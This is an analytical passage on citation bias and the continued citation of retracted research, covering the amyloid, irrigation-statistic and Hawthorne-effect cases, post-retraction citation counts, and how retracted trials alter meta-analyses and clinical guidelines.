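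In amplification, support for a claim grows through papers that contain no data on it. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations increased sevenfold and supportive paths 777-fold. One review lay on 63% of the paths, and four reviews from the same research group together lay on 95%. No review mentioned the critical data, so researchers who relied on reviews would not have learned that it existed.

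Greenberg's third term, invention, covers several ways of creating a fact through citation. For example, one paper suggested that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it and stated as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Greenberg calls this transmutation, because a hypothesis became a fact without any new experiment. Nine of the 37 citations about the timing of the deposits were dead ends, meaning the cited papers did not discuss timing.

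In another case, researchers found no beta amyloid or precursor protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited this work as confirming the claim. Over the next ten years, those three miscitations grew into 7,848 supportive citation paths.

The same habits appeared in grant applications. Greenberg asked the US National Institutes of Health for 27 funded proposals and received nine, which seemed the most relevant. Eight contained citation bias or invention. Only one of their 23 citations to original data drew attention to critical findings.

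Greenberg also simulated a network in which every supportive statement acknowledged the critical evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked as authorities under an algorithm similar to those search engines use to rank web pages, so the ranking depended on what authors chose to cite. The simulation can't show whether they would have changed their minds, and Greenberg did no experiments to test whether the amyloid claim was true.

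### Two numbers about irrigation

In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) applied Greenberg's approach to the much more widely used claims that irrigated farming produces 40% of the world's crops and accounts for 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. They gathered 768 documents that stated the crop figure or were cited for it, and 2,925 for the water figure. Authors typically mention the numbers in the first lines of an introduction, to show that their topic matters, and rarely dispute them.

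Only about 1.5% of the documents cited for these numbers contained original data. Many were dead ends. At least six documents, for example, cited the United Nations' 2014 report on water and energy for the 40% figure, which does not appear in it. According to Puy and colleagues, 40% of citation paths in the food network and 30% in the water network stopped at dead ends. Another 40% and 30%, respectively, stopped at documents that stated the number without data or a source. Adding these shares, they concluded that about 80% of the food belief system and 60% of the water one had formed through amplification.

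These totals are inexact because the formula in the paper's methods can count a document twice. It gives the share of documents in the network from which at least one path leads to an unsupported endpoint, not the share of paths that do. A document that leads to both a dead end and an unsupported statement therefore adds to both shares, even if it also cites good data. In the food network, about 30% of documents were endpoints that cited nothing for the claim, so at most 70% could lead to another document. If the researchers applied the formula as written, they must have counted some of these documents twice.

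The totals may also be too low. About 11% of paths ended at documents the researchers couldn't obtain, and some of those may have been unsupported too. In a literature written with language models, this group could also include references to works that don't exist.

Puy and colleagues gave each document an amplification index to find which ones contributed most. Their formula counts every path that starts at the document, except direct citations to a source of data. A paper that cites only the lorvanil trial would score 0. A paper that cites a review that cites the trial would score 2, because the path to the review and the path through it to the trial both count. In their prose, they describe the index more narrowly, as a count of paths that do not lead to data.

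The average document scored 1.3 in the food network and 1.8 in the water network, but a few scored far higher. One paper gave 23 citations for the water figure, eight of them to dead ends. None of the 39 paths that started from this paper reached data. Long lists of references can make a claim look well supported without adding any evidence.

The numbers also changed as authors passed them on. Along about 9% of paths, an uncertain figure became a definite one, as when an author turned "40–45%" into 40%. Along about 8%, a definite figure became vaguer. The earliest source with data for the food figure was a book by the hydrologist L'vovich, whose estimate covered only grain. He projected that 40% of the grain supply in the year 2000 would have to come from irrigation. Only one document in the network cited him.

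Unlike Greenberg, Puy and colleagues also tested whether the claims were right. They combined the available datasets and models in thousands of simulated calculations and found that irrigation could account for between 18% and 50% of the grain they examined. For water, the full range was 45% to 90%, but 95% of the simulated values fell between 70% and 85%. The familiar 70% is therefore quite plausible, though towards the low end of the estimates, which shows that a claim can spread through very poor citations and still be roughly correct.

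### Citing a critique in support of the claim it attacks

*Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* (Letrud and Hernes, 2019) tested whether published critiques stop a bad claim, using the Hawthorne effect, the idea that people change their behaviour when they know somebody is observing them. The effect is named after a factory where researchers studied workers in the 1920s and 1930s. Letrud and Hernes chose three widely cited critiques and read the articles that cited them. Franke and Kaul (1978) reanalysed the factory data and endorsed earlier criticism of the effect, Jones (1992) found little or no evidence of it, and Wickström and Bendix (2000) argued that the term was too vague to be useful.

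| Critique | Citing articles read | Affirmed the effect | Affirmed it and cited the critique as support | Neutral | Rejected the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franke and Kaul | 277 | 197 | 189 | 63 | 17 |
| Jones | 140 | 103 | 60 | 19 | 18 |
| Wickström and Bendix | 196 | 168 | 155 | 23 | 5 |
| Total | 613 | 468 | 404 | 105 | 40 |

About three quarters of the articles affirmed the effect, and most of those presented the critique as support for it. Letrud and Hernes think many authors had not read or understood what they cited. They suggest the critiques may have helped the idea spread by giving authors another respectable source to cite.

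However, their classification was strict. Many of the "affirming" articles mentioned a critique only when explaining how their authors had tried to avoid the Hawthorne effect in their own experiments. An article that described the effect as disputed but treated it as real when discussing its methods also counted as affirming. Some of these authors may have taken a sensible precaution, since people can react to observation even if the factory studies never showed it.

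A critique may also persuade readers who never cite it. Researchers whom Jones persuaded would have little reason to mention the effect again, so they would not appear in the count. The study therefore shows that the published discussion still favoured the effect, but not how many readers changed their minds.

### A retracted result that seemed to stop after one step

*Propagation of errors in citation networks* (van der Vet and Nijveen, 2016) started from a retracted paper instead of a claim, and reached a more reassuring conclusion about indirect spread. In that paper, published in *Nature* in December 2012, Narayan and colleagues reported that blocking the enzyme SIRT2 prevents a form of cell death. They retracted it in February 2014, after several other groups failed to reproduce the result.

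Van der Vet and Nijveen used the citation database Scopus to collect every paper that cited Narayan's retracted paper, then every paper that cited those, and so on until they found no more. By March 2015, the network contained 1,626 papers. Only 57 cited the retracted paper directly, and just two of these indicated that its result was in doubt. One called the result controversial, and the other mentioned the retraction.

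This is less damning than it sounds, because 37 of the 57 papers were already in the database two weeks after the retraction and could hardly have mentioned it. One of the 37 was the failed replication that prompted the retraction. It is fairer to count only the 20 papers added during the following year. Two of them acknowledged the problem, and some of the other 18 were probably in press when the retraction appeared.

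The remaining papers, more than 1,500, cited Narayan's only through a chain of other papers. Van der Vet and Nijveen searched Scopus for articles with words beginning "sirt" and "necro", and read only the ten indirect citers that matched. They found no trace of the retracted result in those ten. One said that SIRT2 affects cell death, but it cited a source outside the network for this.

The retracted result may also be right. Van der Vet and Nijveen noted two later papers, by researchers unconnected with either side, that suggested it was not flawed. The 2023 review *SIRT2 plays complex roles in neuroinflammation neuroimmunology-associated disorders* still states that reducing SIRT2 limits this kind of cell death and describes a further mechanism. Papers that repeat a retracted claim are therefore not always spreading an error.

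### Why the studies disagree about indirect spread

Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers built their networks. Greenberg began with statements of a claim, so every paper in his network discussed it, and he included only the citations that concerned it. Van der Vet and Nijveen began with a paper and followed every later citation, whatever its purpose. A paper three steps from Narayan's might cite a study for its laboratory method, and that study might have cited a review for something else. This helps explain why most of the 1,626 papers had nothing to do with SIRT2 and cell death, which makes their number a poor measure of how far the result could have travelled.

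The claims had also circulated for different lengths of time. Greenberg's network covered about 15 years, and the irrigation figures had been in use for about 50. Van der Vet and Nijveen's network ended 27 months after the *Nature* paper appeared, when 64% of the papers in it had not yet been cited. By then, claims that passed from a paper to a review and then to other papers would only just have begun to appear.

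A specific claim is also easier to trace to its source. Van der Vet and Nijveen point out that anyone writing about SIRT2 and this form of cell death would probably know the *Nature* paper and cite it directly. The 70% figure for water fits the introduction of almost any paper on irrigation, and authors can take it from hundreds of documents. Similarly, a machine-made falsehood may be easy to trace if it is an invented trial with a striking result, but a vague background claim can lose its nonexistent reference as soon as someone repeats it from a later paper.

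Of the 57 papers that cited the SIRT2 paper directly, 28 were reviews, and all but one of these presented its main finding as fact. One of the 28, a broad review of this type of cell death, was the most cited paper in the network, with 111 citations, but authors could cite it for any of its many topics. The reviews in Greenberg's network dealt with one disease, and amyloid was often central to their account of it, so an author who cited one was more likely to repeat the amyloid claim.

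The study's most important weakness is its search for indirect spread, which makes it weak evidence that none happened. As Puy and colleagues explain, Scopus searches only titles, abstracts and keywords, so it would miss a passing mention in an introduction. Nearly all of the 57 direct citers repeated the retracted result, yet the keyword search found only 10 of the 57. If indirect citers were equally hard to find and ten of them had repeated the result, there would be about a one in seven chance that the search missed all ten.

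*The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) measured indirect influence on a larger scale. It used a language-processing model to score, from 1 to 5, how closely a citing sentence matched a finding in the cited paper. It compared about 50,000 pairs of papers that cited the same claim from the same source. In each pair, one paper also cited an intermediary that had itself cited the source. That paper scored 0.06 lower on average, and its score tended to be lower when the intermediary had reported the claim less faithfully.

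The difference is small, and a lower score may reflect a harmless generalisation instead of a miscitation. But the study compared only papers that cited the original source, and authors who cite just a review may distort a claim more.

Authors can also distort a claim when they cite the original source directly. Chen and his co-authors describe a short letter from 1980 about opioid use among hospital inpatients, which later authors cited as evidence that prescribing opioids was safe. By 2017 the letter had more than 600 citations, and fewer than 20% of the citing publications mentioned that the patients were in hospital.

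In *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) followed citations up to six steps from retracted papers and concluded that the harm grew with distance. They defined harm as receiving fewer citations than expected for the journal and field. In the fourth year after publication, the median shortfall was 19% for papers that cited a retracted paper directly, 27% for papers two steps away and 47% for papers six steps away.

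The researchers did not look for the false claims themselves, so this does not show that papers further away were more likely to repeat one. A shortfall may not reflect harm either. A few papers collect a large share of all citations, so if the expected number is an average, most papers will fall below it whether or not they are linked to a retraction.

### How far single cases generalise

These studies cannot show how often false claims spread, because the researchers mostly chose claims or papers that had already attracted attention. Letrud and Hernes required the critiques they studied to have many citations. Van der Vet and Nijveen told Retraction Watch (*How much does a retracted result pollute the field?*, 2016) that they had "no thorough selection procedure" but wanted a paper that many people would read. They also avoided cases of misconduct. If only two papers ever repeated an invented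 result, its citation network would be too small to attract a case study.

The strength of citation bias varies greatly between topics. In Greenberg's study, papers that supported the claim received over 20 times as many citations each as papers critical of it. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A* (2019) covers research on a chemical used in plastics, where papers that reported harm were only 1.5 times as likely to be cited as those that didn't.

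Awareness of retractions varies as much. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) cites a large count in which only 5.4% of post-retraction citations in biomedical articles mentioned the retraction. But *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* (2019) found that 360 of the 502 works citing Andrew Wakefield's notorious study linking vaccination to autism from 2011 to 2018 noted its retraction. A case study could therefore suggest that most authors notice retractions or that hardly any do, depending on whether it traced only Wakefield's paper or only Narayan's.

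## Counts of citations to retracted papers

Studies with large samples depend less on which papers a researcher picks. Across these studies, authors who cite a retracted paper seldom mention the retraction. The results differ on whether retraction reduces citation at all, mostly because some studies compare a paper only with its own earlier citation counts and others compare it with similar unretracted papers. The better comparisons suggest that retraction prevents about half of the expected citations in the first year and about two thirds in the second.

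### How often citing authors mention the retraction

Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, started with all 7,813 papers that PubMed listed as retracted in August 2020. They searched about two million open-access articles and found 48,134 sentences citing these papers, of which 13,252 came from articles published after the calendar year of the retraction. They treated the retraction year separately because many authors who cited a paper that year would have submitted their manuscripts before the retraction notice appeared. One study they cite found that medical journals took a median of 224 days to publish a submitted paper, and up to 1,034.

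To find acknowledgements, they looked in and around each citing sentence for words such as "retracted" and "withdrawn", and checked whether the article also cited the retraction notice. They then read every match to remove false ones such as "withdrawal symptoms". Only 722 of the 13,252 citations acknowledged the retraction, the 5.4% that Mohasel Arjomandi cites.

Earlier studies that Hsiao and Schneider list found that a similar share of citations to ordinary retracted papers mentioned the retraction, from 2.9% in a 1990 study of 82 medical papers to 4.2% in a 2016 study of 265. Citations to notorious papers mention the retraction more often. For two retracted Covid-19 papers, 95 of 200 citations did.

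The 5.4% figure understates how many researchers hear about retractions. Some authors may know about a retraction and not mention it, or mark it only in the reference list, where this search would probably miss it. More importantly, authors who learn of a retraction often drop the citation, so they are never counted. Suppose 100 authors would have cited a paper, but 60 hear of its retraction and leave it out. If 2 of the other 40 mention the retraction, the count would suggest 5% awareness, although at least 62 of the 100 knew. The low share is better evidence that readers of the citing papers get no warning.

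Authors also used papers in much the same way after retraction as before. The share of citations in introductions rose from 24% to 30%, and the share in methods sections fell from 7% to 5%. Even among the 722 citations that acknowledged a retraction, 63% presented the paper as related work and only 9% as an example of problematic science.

*Post retraction citations in context* (Bar-Ilan and Halevi, 2017) classifies the tone of citations in 238 documents from 2015 and early 2016 that cited any of 15 papers Elsevier had retracted by October 2014. Of these documents, 198 (83%) cited the retracted work as legitimate support for their own, 28 were neutral and 12 were negative. The exception was a disputed study of rats fed genetically modified maize, for which 9 of 23 citing documents were negative and 6 positive.

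However, Bar-Ilan and Halevi chose the 15 from 987 retracted papers because each had received more than ten citations in that period. This excludes papers that authors had stopped citing, so the sample can't show how often retraction fails to stop citations. Not every positive citation spread a false finding, either. Eight of the 15 retractions involved plagiarism or duplicate publication, which need not make a result wrong. Eight involved manipulated data or images, including one that also involved plagiarism or duplicate publication.

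### How a before-and-after count misleads

Zhu, Jia and Leung (2024), in *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, concluded that retraction was not associated with fewer citations. They reviewed 887 retracted papers on microRNAs, short RNA molecules that researchers have proposed as markers of cancer and other diseases. The papers received 6,327 citations after retraction. Of the 792 papers cited at least once, 621 (78%) were cited after retraction, and 238 (30%) were cited more often after retraction than before.

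These numbers don't show how often the papers would have been cited if they hadn't been retracted. Citations to a paper usually rise for a few years and then decline, and journals took a median of 22 months to retract these papers. Many were therefore probably retracted before their citations would have peaked. Zhu and his co-authors also point out that citations after retraction accumulated over time, but that total would rise even if the papers were cited less each year.

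The periods before and after a retraction can differ greatly in length. The first entry in Retraction Watch's *Top 10 most highly cited retracted papers*, a stem cell paper from 2002, received 4,492 citations in the 22 years before its retraction in 2024 and 35 after. In computer science, Shepperd and Yousefi (2023) found a median of only 68 days between publication and retraction in *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science*, which leaves almost no pre-retraction period for comparison.

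Matched controls, the similar but unretracted papers that Memon and colleagues used to estimate expected citations, help with both problems.

Suppose a typical paper on sleep drugs receives 2, 6, 10, 10, 8, 6 and 4 citations in its first seven years, and 9 over the next five. A journal retracts paper A after two years, which halves its later citations. Another journal retracts paper B after seven years, which doesn't affect its citations. Each has a control paper that follows the typical pattern.

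| | Paper A | Control for A | Paper B | Control for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations before the retraction | 8 in 2 years | 8 in 2 years | 46 in 7 years | 46 in 7 years |
| Citations in the next 5 years | 19 | 38 | 9 | 9 |
| Yearly average before | 4.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Yearly average after | 3.8 | 7.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Comparison with the controls correctly shows that A lost half of its expected citations after retraction and B lost none. In the raw totals, however, A's citations more than doubled after retraction and B's fell by four fifths. Yearly averages correct for the unequal periods, but A still looks almost unaffected and B's rate falls by 73%.

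Published averages show citations both rising and falling after retraction, as one would expect from this example. *Supplementary Table 7. Citations of retracted papers* lists a 2008 study in which the average rose from 13.8 citations before retraction to 15.8 after, and a 2016 study in which it fell from 9.8 to 4.6. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* improves on these by using yearly rates. For papers in the most highly ranked journals, the median fell from 2.69 citations a year to 0.85, but some of that decline would have happened anyway as the papers aged.

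### What comparisons with unretracted papers show

Zhu and colleagues collected controls, and the comparison undercuts their conclusion. They matched a random tenth of the retracted papers to 1,620 unretracted papers by journal, month of publication and number of authors. The retracted papers were less likely than the controls to receive more citations after the retraction date than before it (odds ratio 0.62, 95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.96).

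Zhu and colleagues instead emphasised that the number of citations after retraction did not differ significantly between the groups. But they had not matched the papers on earlier citations, so a retracted paper that had been cited more than its control could lose many citations and still be cited as often as the control after retraction.

Researchers can allow for a different starting point by comparing changes instead of totals. If *B* is the yearly number of citations before the retraction and *A* the number after, the share of expected citations that a retracted paper keeps is

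(A_retracted / B_retracted) / (A_control / B_control).

*Self-correction in science* (Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl, 2022) compared over 3,000 retracted papers with as many controls for five years on either side of the retraction. The retracted papers went from about 5 citations a year to 2, while the controls went from 4 to 5. The paper describes this as a fall of about 60%, the gap between 2 and 5. Adjusting for the retracted papers' higher initial citation rate gives (2/5) / (5/4) = 0.32, or a fall of 68%. This adjustment assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same proportion without the retraction, and the averages are too rounded for the difference between 60% and 68% to mean much.

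The largest recent comparison, by Mohasel Arjomandi, matches 11,788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 with controls from the same journal and year. In each of the five years before the retraction year, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the controls. They received 0.66 times as many in the first year after the retraction year and 0.47 times as many in the second. If the ratio would otherwise have stayed at 1.3, the retracted papers lost about 49% of their expected citations in the first year and 64% in the second.

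The steady lead before the notices appeared makes the result more convincing, because the lead should have shrunk if researchers had already been abandoning these papers. The larger loss in the second year fits a publishing delay, since some articles that came out in the first year would already have been in press when the journal issued its notice. The retracted papers still received about two citations each in the second year.

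Losses may grow further with time. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) compared each retracted paper with two controls from the Web of Science, a large citation index. The controls were from the same field and year and had nearly the same citation history up to the retraction, one with slightly more citations and one with slightly fewer. Five or more years after the retraction, yearly citations were 86% below the controls when the authors had reported the error themselves, and 82% below when they had not. Earlier biomedical studies cited in the paper had found losses of 35–65%.

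Matching doesn't remove every difference between retracted papers and their controls. Memon and colleagues caution that fraud, error or poor methods could have reduced a retracted paper's later citations even without a retraction notice. A scandal can also discourage researchers from citing a paper whether or not the journal acts. Comparison with the controls therefore measures the combined effect of the retraction and whatever became known around the same time.

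The Scientist's *Integrity concerns fail to slow citation of problematic papers* describes a study that found "little evidence" that editorial notices changed the citation rate of clinical trials. The trials had more than 10,000 citations in total, and those with and without a notice followed similar curves, peaking 45 to 65 months after publication. But some of the notices were expressions of concern, in which a journal warns of unresolved doubts, rather than retractions. The trials without notices also came from the same group of problematic papers, so suspicion may have reduced their citations too.

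### What the share of papers cited again can and cannot show

Many studies report the number of retracted papers cited at least once after retraction. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, randomly sampled 400 papers retracted at least two years earlier and found 397 in OpenAlex. Of these, 212 (53%) were cited by at least one work published a year or more after the retraction. Shepperd and Yousefi found that 76 of 120 retracted computer science papers (63%) were cited after retraction.

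The share of retracted papers that are cited again does not show how far their citations fell, since a paper that went from 50 citations a year to one would still count. The share also rises the longer researchers wait before counting. In Gracia's sample, the median paper had one late citation and a single paper received 637 of the 2,210, so an average describes very few of the papers.

Lifetime citation scores don't separate citations made before a retraction from those made after it. Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight*, found that about half of 335 retracted papers on AI had above-average citations for their field, and took this as a sign of persistent influence. But a paper could have reached that score before it was retracted.

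The number of articles citing retracted work can also rise even when each retraction works fairly well. Cabanac and Weber-Boer, in *Postretraction References in Biomedical and Clinical Sciences*, found 674 articles citing already-retracted work in 2005 and 13,927 in 2024. By their counts, the share of all articles in these fields that cited such work rose from 0.18% to about 1.4%. The number grew partly because there are many more retracted papers to cite. According to Mohasel Arjomandi, 13,210 papers received their first retraction notice in 2023, more than in any earlier year.

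Even if every author stopped citing a paper once it was retracted, its earlier citations would remain. In Hsiao and Schneider's data, the average retracted paper had 12.9 citations from before the year of its retraction, 2.7 from that year and 6.2 from later years, so about 72% came before the end of the retraction year. This share will fall somewhat as recently retracted papers collect more citations, but it suggests that detecting a fabricated study quickly matters at least as much as how authors respond to the retraction notice.

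### Why authors keep citing retracted papers

Some authors never see a warning because they read an unmarked copy. Shepperd and Yousefi searched Google Scholar for 120 retracted computer science papers and found that only 98 (about 82%) were clearly labelled as retracted in at least one public version. Other versions of those 98 papers may still lack the label. The typical paper had three versions online and one had 18, many of them in university archives and other collections that the publisher doesn't control.

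Publishers' own copies tend to be better marked. *Integrity in Radiation Oncology Research*, a 2026 review, found a watermark on 93.5% of 108 retracted articles. But a PDF saved before the retraction will not have one, so an author who relies on that copy could miss the retraction. None of these citation counts measures how often this happens.

Bar-Ilan and Halevi suggest that free access may also contribute to citations of retracted papers. All 15 papers in their sample appeared in journals that charge readers, but Elsevier made them free after retracting them. A reader without a subscription could therefore open the retracted paper more easily than a sound one on the same topic. Bar-Ilan and Halevi did not test whether free access increased citations.

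Databases also differ in which papers they mark as retracted. Hsiao and Schneider cite a check of 150 retracted papers in which PubMed labelled all of them and CINAHL, an index of nursing and allied health research, labelled none. Mohasel Arjomandi found that PubMed had no retraction flag for about 11% of its papers that the Retraction Watch database lists as retracted. The copy of the Retraction Watch database used in the study was also missing 3,205 papers that were flagged in PubMed.

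A retraction flag can also get lost when records move between programs. In a comment on Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds*, a reader described downloading the records of 47 retracted papers in bulk from the Web of Science. The retractions appeared only in the article type field, and the reference manager EndNote gave no alert. This is one person's experience, but it shows how an author could use a well-marked database and still miss the warning.

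Better labels would not reach everyone. OpenAlex flagged 392 of the 397 papers in Gracia's sample as retracted, and more than half still received late citations. A flag helps only if the author or their software checks the record again before publication.

Authors who copy references have little reason to check for retractions, and a reference list that predates a retraction contains no warning of it. Hsiao and Schneider found that 79% of articles citing a paper after its retraction mentioned it only once, compared with 70% of those citing a paper before its retraction. The difference is consistent with copying, although an author may also mention a paper only once after reading it carefully.

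Some papers rely on a retracted paper without citing it, so neither a citation count nor a check for retracted references would find them. Hsiao and Schneider describe a 2020 study of a fraudulent clinical trial, in which Schneider and colleagues identified 35 papers that described the trial's methods or results after its retraction. They then identified 161 later papers that cited those 35. Of those 161, 23 relied on information from the trial without citing it.

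Other authors may see the notice and decide the result still stands. In Bar-Ilan and Halevi's sample, the notice for a paper on a protein involved in Alzheimer's disease included its authors' statement that errors in their figures did not affect its conclusions. Shepperd and Yousefi found little or no information about the reason for about 56% of the computer science retractions they examined, compared with 26% in other fields. An author who doesn't know whether a paper was retracted for plagiarism or invented data has to guess whether its finding is safe to use.

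Some of the citing papers may be fraudulent, and a clearer warning would do little to prevent those citations. Journals later retracted 12 of 414 articles (2.9%) that had cited retracted microRNA papers, compared with 0.5% of similar articles that had not. But the other 97% had not been retracted, and poor research alone is unlikely to explain so many citations. Mohasel Arjomandi found that 0.47% of papers funded by the US National Institutes of Health and 0.48% of other biomedical papers cited work in a year after its retraction.

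## Retracted trials in systematic reviews and clinical guidelines

Retracted trials can distort the pooled estimates that doctors rely on. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), known as the VITALITY study, is the largest attempt to measure this distortion. Removing the retracted trials changed the direction or statistical significance of the results in about a fifth of the meta-analyses that had included them. But most of the retracted trials did not appear in any meta-analysis the researchers found, and there is little direct evidence of how often guideline recommendations depended on those that did.

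### How VITALITY recalculated the meta-analyses

Xu and colleagues found 1,330 retracted randomised trials in humans in the Retraction Watch database. They included retractions for any reason, and about 71% involved a problem with the data. They then searched Google Scholar and Scopus for later works that cited each trial. Among 82,398 citations, they found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled at least one of the trials, whether before or after its retraction.

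These reviews contained 4,095 suitable meta-analyses. Two groups of trained volunteers independently copied the data, and the researchers reproduced the published results to within 0.01 for 3,902 of them, from 807 reviews. They then removed the retracted trials and recalculated the results by the same statistical method. Because they had reproduced the original results first, they could be confident that any difference came from removing the trials and not from a copying error or a different formula.

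| Change after removing retracted trials | Number of meta-analyses | Adjusted share (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 392 | 8.4% (6.8–10.1%) |
| Statistical significance | 692 | 16.0% (14.2–17.9%) |
| Both direction and significance | 218 | 3.9% (2.5–5.2%) |
| Direction, significance or both | 866 | 20.6% (18.5–22.8%) |
| Size of the effect, by more than 50% | 659 | 15.7% (13.5–17.9%) |

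The adjusted shares differ from the raw ones (692 of 3,902 is 17.7%) because the statistical model accounts for overlap among the meta-analyses, many of which came from the same review or included the same retracted trial.

If a meta-analysis changed in both direction and significance, its result must have been non-significant either before or after the recalculation. Xu and colleagues also looked for meta-analyses that went from a significant effect in one direction to a significant effect in the other. The total for the two groups together was still 218, so apparently there were none.

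Many of the 218 meta-analyses may not have changed direction. In 205 of the 4,095 suitable meta-analyses, every trial had been retracted, and the researchers counted this as a change in both direction and significance. If most of these 205 were among the 3,902 meta-analyses the researchers reproduced, they could account for most of the 218. Losing all the evidence on a treatment is serious, but it doesn't show that the treatment has the opposite effect.

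Small meta-analyses were the most vulnerable. The odds of a change in direction were 2.6 times as high for a meta-analysis of ten studies as for one of 20 or more. Each trial usually carries more weight when there are fewer of them. About 85% of the meta-analyses included only one retracted trial, and the median share of retracted trials was one in six.

Results about harms changed direction more often than results about benefits (11.6% versus 8.0%). Xu and colleagues point out that harms are usually rarer, which makes the estimates less certain, and that fewer trials report them. A retracted trial may therefore distort a review's conclusions about a drug's safety more than its conclusions about whether the drug works.

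### How much of the change came from false data

Removing a sound trial can also change a result, especially one that was barely significant. In a response to VITALITY published in The BMJ (2025), one reader argued that a 16% change in significance might be expected just from having fewer trials. The reader was more concerned about the changes in the direction of effects and the large changes in their size. Removing randomly chosen sound trials from similar meta-analyses would show how much change to expect by chance, but VITALITY did not include this comparison.

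The paper's closest substitute is a comparison by reason for retraction. When the retracted trials had data problems, removing them changed the direction of the effect in 8.5% of meta-analyses, its statistical significance in 15.7%, and its size by more than half in 16.7%. For trials retracted for other reasons, the paper gives 8.0%, 16.0% and 15.7%. However, these last three figures and their confidence intervals are identical to those for outcomes that measure benefits, so they are probably a copying error.

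Working backwards from the overall rates gives roughly 8%, 17% and 13% for the trials without data problems. If these estimates are about right, removing those trials changed direction and significance about as often as removing trials with bad data. Much of the 16% would then come from having one fewer trial to analyze, and the figure would overstate how often false data misled reviewers. The comparison is imperfect even with exact numbers, because a trial retracted for a fake peer review may also contain invented data that the retraction notice doesn't mention.

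### Why other studies found less influence

Fanelli, Wong and Moher (2021), in *What difference might retractions make?*, concluded that retracted studies had only a modest effect on meta-analyses. Of 229 meta-analyses from 2013 to 2016 that cited a retracted study, they could recalculate 50 that had included one in their pooled result. On average, the estimate with the retracted study was 98.6% as large as the estimate without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. In 48 of the 50, the recalculated estimate fell within the original 95% confidence interval.

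With the retracted study included, individual estimates ranged from 48% to 270% of their size without it, a spread that the average does not show. Studies retracted for problems with data, methods or results tended to make the pooled effect larger, while those retracted for other reasons tended to make it smaller. This difference was no longer significant once Fanelli and colleagues removed two extreme cases.

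Staying within the original confidence interval is also an easy test to pass. Suppose six equally large trials of lorvanil, the imaginary sleep drug, each have a standard error of 12 minutes. Five are genuine and find an average gain of 5 minutes of sleep. The sixth is invented and reports a gain of 45 minutes.

| | Pooled gain in sleep | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All six trials | 11.7 minutes | 2.1 to 21.3 |
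| Five honest trials | 5.0 minutes | −5.5 to 15.5 |

Without the invented trial, the effect shrinks by 57% to 5 minutes and is no longer significant, so VITALITY would record a change in both size and significance. But 5 minutes is still inside the original interval, so the result passes the other test. It would fail that test only if the invented trial reported a gain of more than about 63 minutes.

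Graña Possamai, Cabanac and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of measure when they recalculated 166 meta-analyses from 50 systematic reviews in the 25 leading general medical journals. According to CRESS, the French research centre where some of them work, 96% of the new estimates stayed within the original interval, the same share as in the earlier study. However, 11% of the results changed in significance, and 19% of the effects changed in size by at least half.

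| | Xu and colleagues | Graña Possamai and colleagues | Fanelli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analyses recalculated | 3,902 | 166 | 50 |
| New estimate within the original interval | – | 96% | 96% |
| Significance changed | 16.0% | 11% | – |
| Size changed by about half or more | 15.7% | 19% | – |

The findings of the three studies therefore differ less than their conclusions suggest, but some real differences remain. All but one of the meta-analyses that Fanelli and colleagues recalculated contained a single retracted study, while some in VITALITY contained as many as 37. Fanelli's team also used only one meta-analysis from each paper, and half of the retractions they examined were unrelated to data, methods or results.

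Graña Possamai and colleagues also found that in 14% of the 50 reviews, removing the retracted studies would have changed the interpretation of the abstract's findings in a clinically meaningful way. This may be their most useful figure for a doctor who reads only the abstract.

The influence can be much greater when one flawed trial is central to a topic. Fanelli and colleagues cite a study which found that one clinical trial with falsified data significantly affected 10 of the 22 meta-analyses that included it. They caution against generalising from this, since the study covered only one trial and the meta-analyses addressed very similar questions. *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* describes a meta-analysis of ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, for COVID-19. The meta-analysis found that the drug reduced deaths, but this result no longer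 held after two publications were removed.

### From a review to a guideline

Xu and colleagues describe four routes by which a flawed trial can reach a guideline. A guideline panel may use the trial directly or read a review that includes it. The trial may also influence the design of later trials, whose results then reach the panel directly or through a review. VITALITY measured only the route in which a review pools a retracted trial and a guideline uses that review.

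The researchers looked for English-language guidelines that summarised evidence from the 68 reviews containing the 218 most seriously affected meta-analyses. They found 157 documents, of which 89 were clinical practice guidelines and most of the rest were consensus or position statements. Professional and academic associations had produced 86% of them.

He, Zhai and Zhang argue in *Nuancing the Interpretation of the Impact of Retracted Trials*, a response to VITALITY, that a guideline's recommendations do not necessarily depend on the retracted trials in a review it uses. They note that guideline panels also consider the certainty of the evidence, the balance of benefits and harms, and patients' values. They also want future studies to give more weight to outcomes such as death than to less important ones.

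One example in VITALITY is a 2006 review that compared droperidol and granisetron, two drugs that prevent nausea after surgery. In 19 trials, patients given droperidol were 36% more likely to feel nauseous (risk ratio 1.36, 95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.77). Only three of the trials had not been retracted, and these gave a risk ratio of 0.94 (0.67 to 1.33). The apparent advantage of granisetron disappears, but three trials are too few to show that droperidol is as good or better.

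This counts as a change in both direction and significance. A 2014 guideline from the Society for Ambulatory Anaesthesia drew on the review but did not use the nausea comparison, so this error did not affect the guideline's recommendations through the review.

The same review also pooled eight trials of whether droperidol causes dizziness, all of which were later retracted. In this case the guideline did cite meta-analyses to support a related statement, that the safety of antinausea drugs was "well established", but the statement covered the whole class of drugs. The original result for droperidol was also very uncertain (risk ratio 1.01, interval 0.40 to 2.54), so it was weak evidence of safety even before the retractions.

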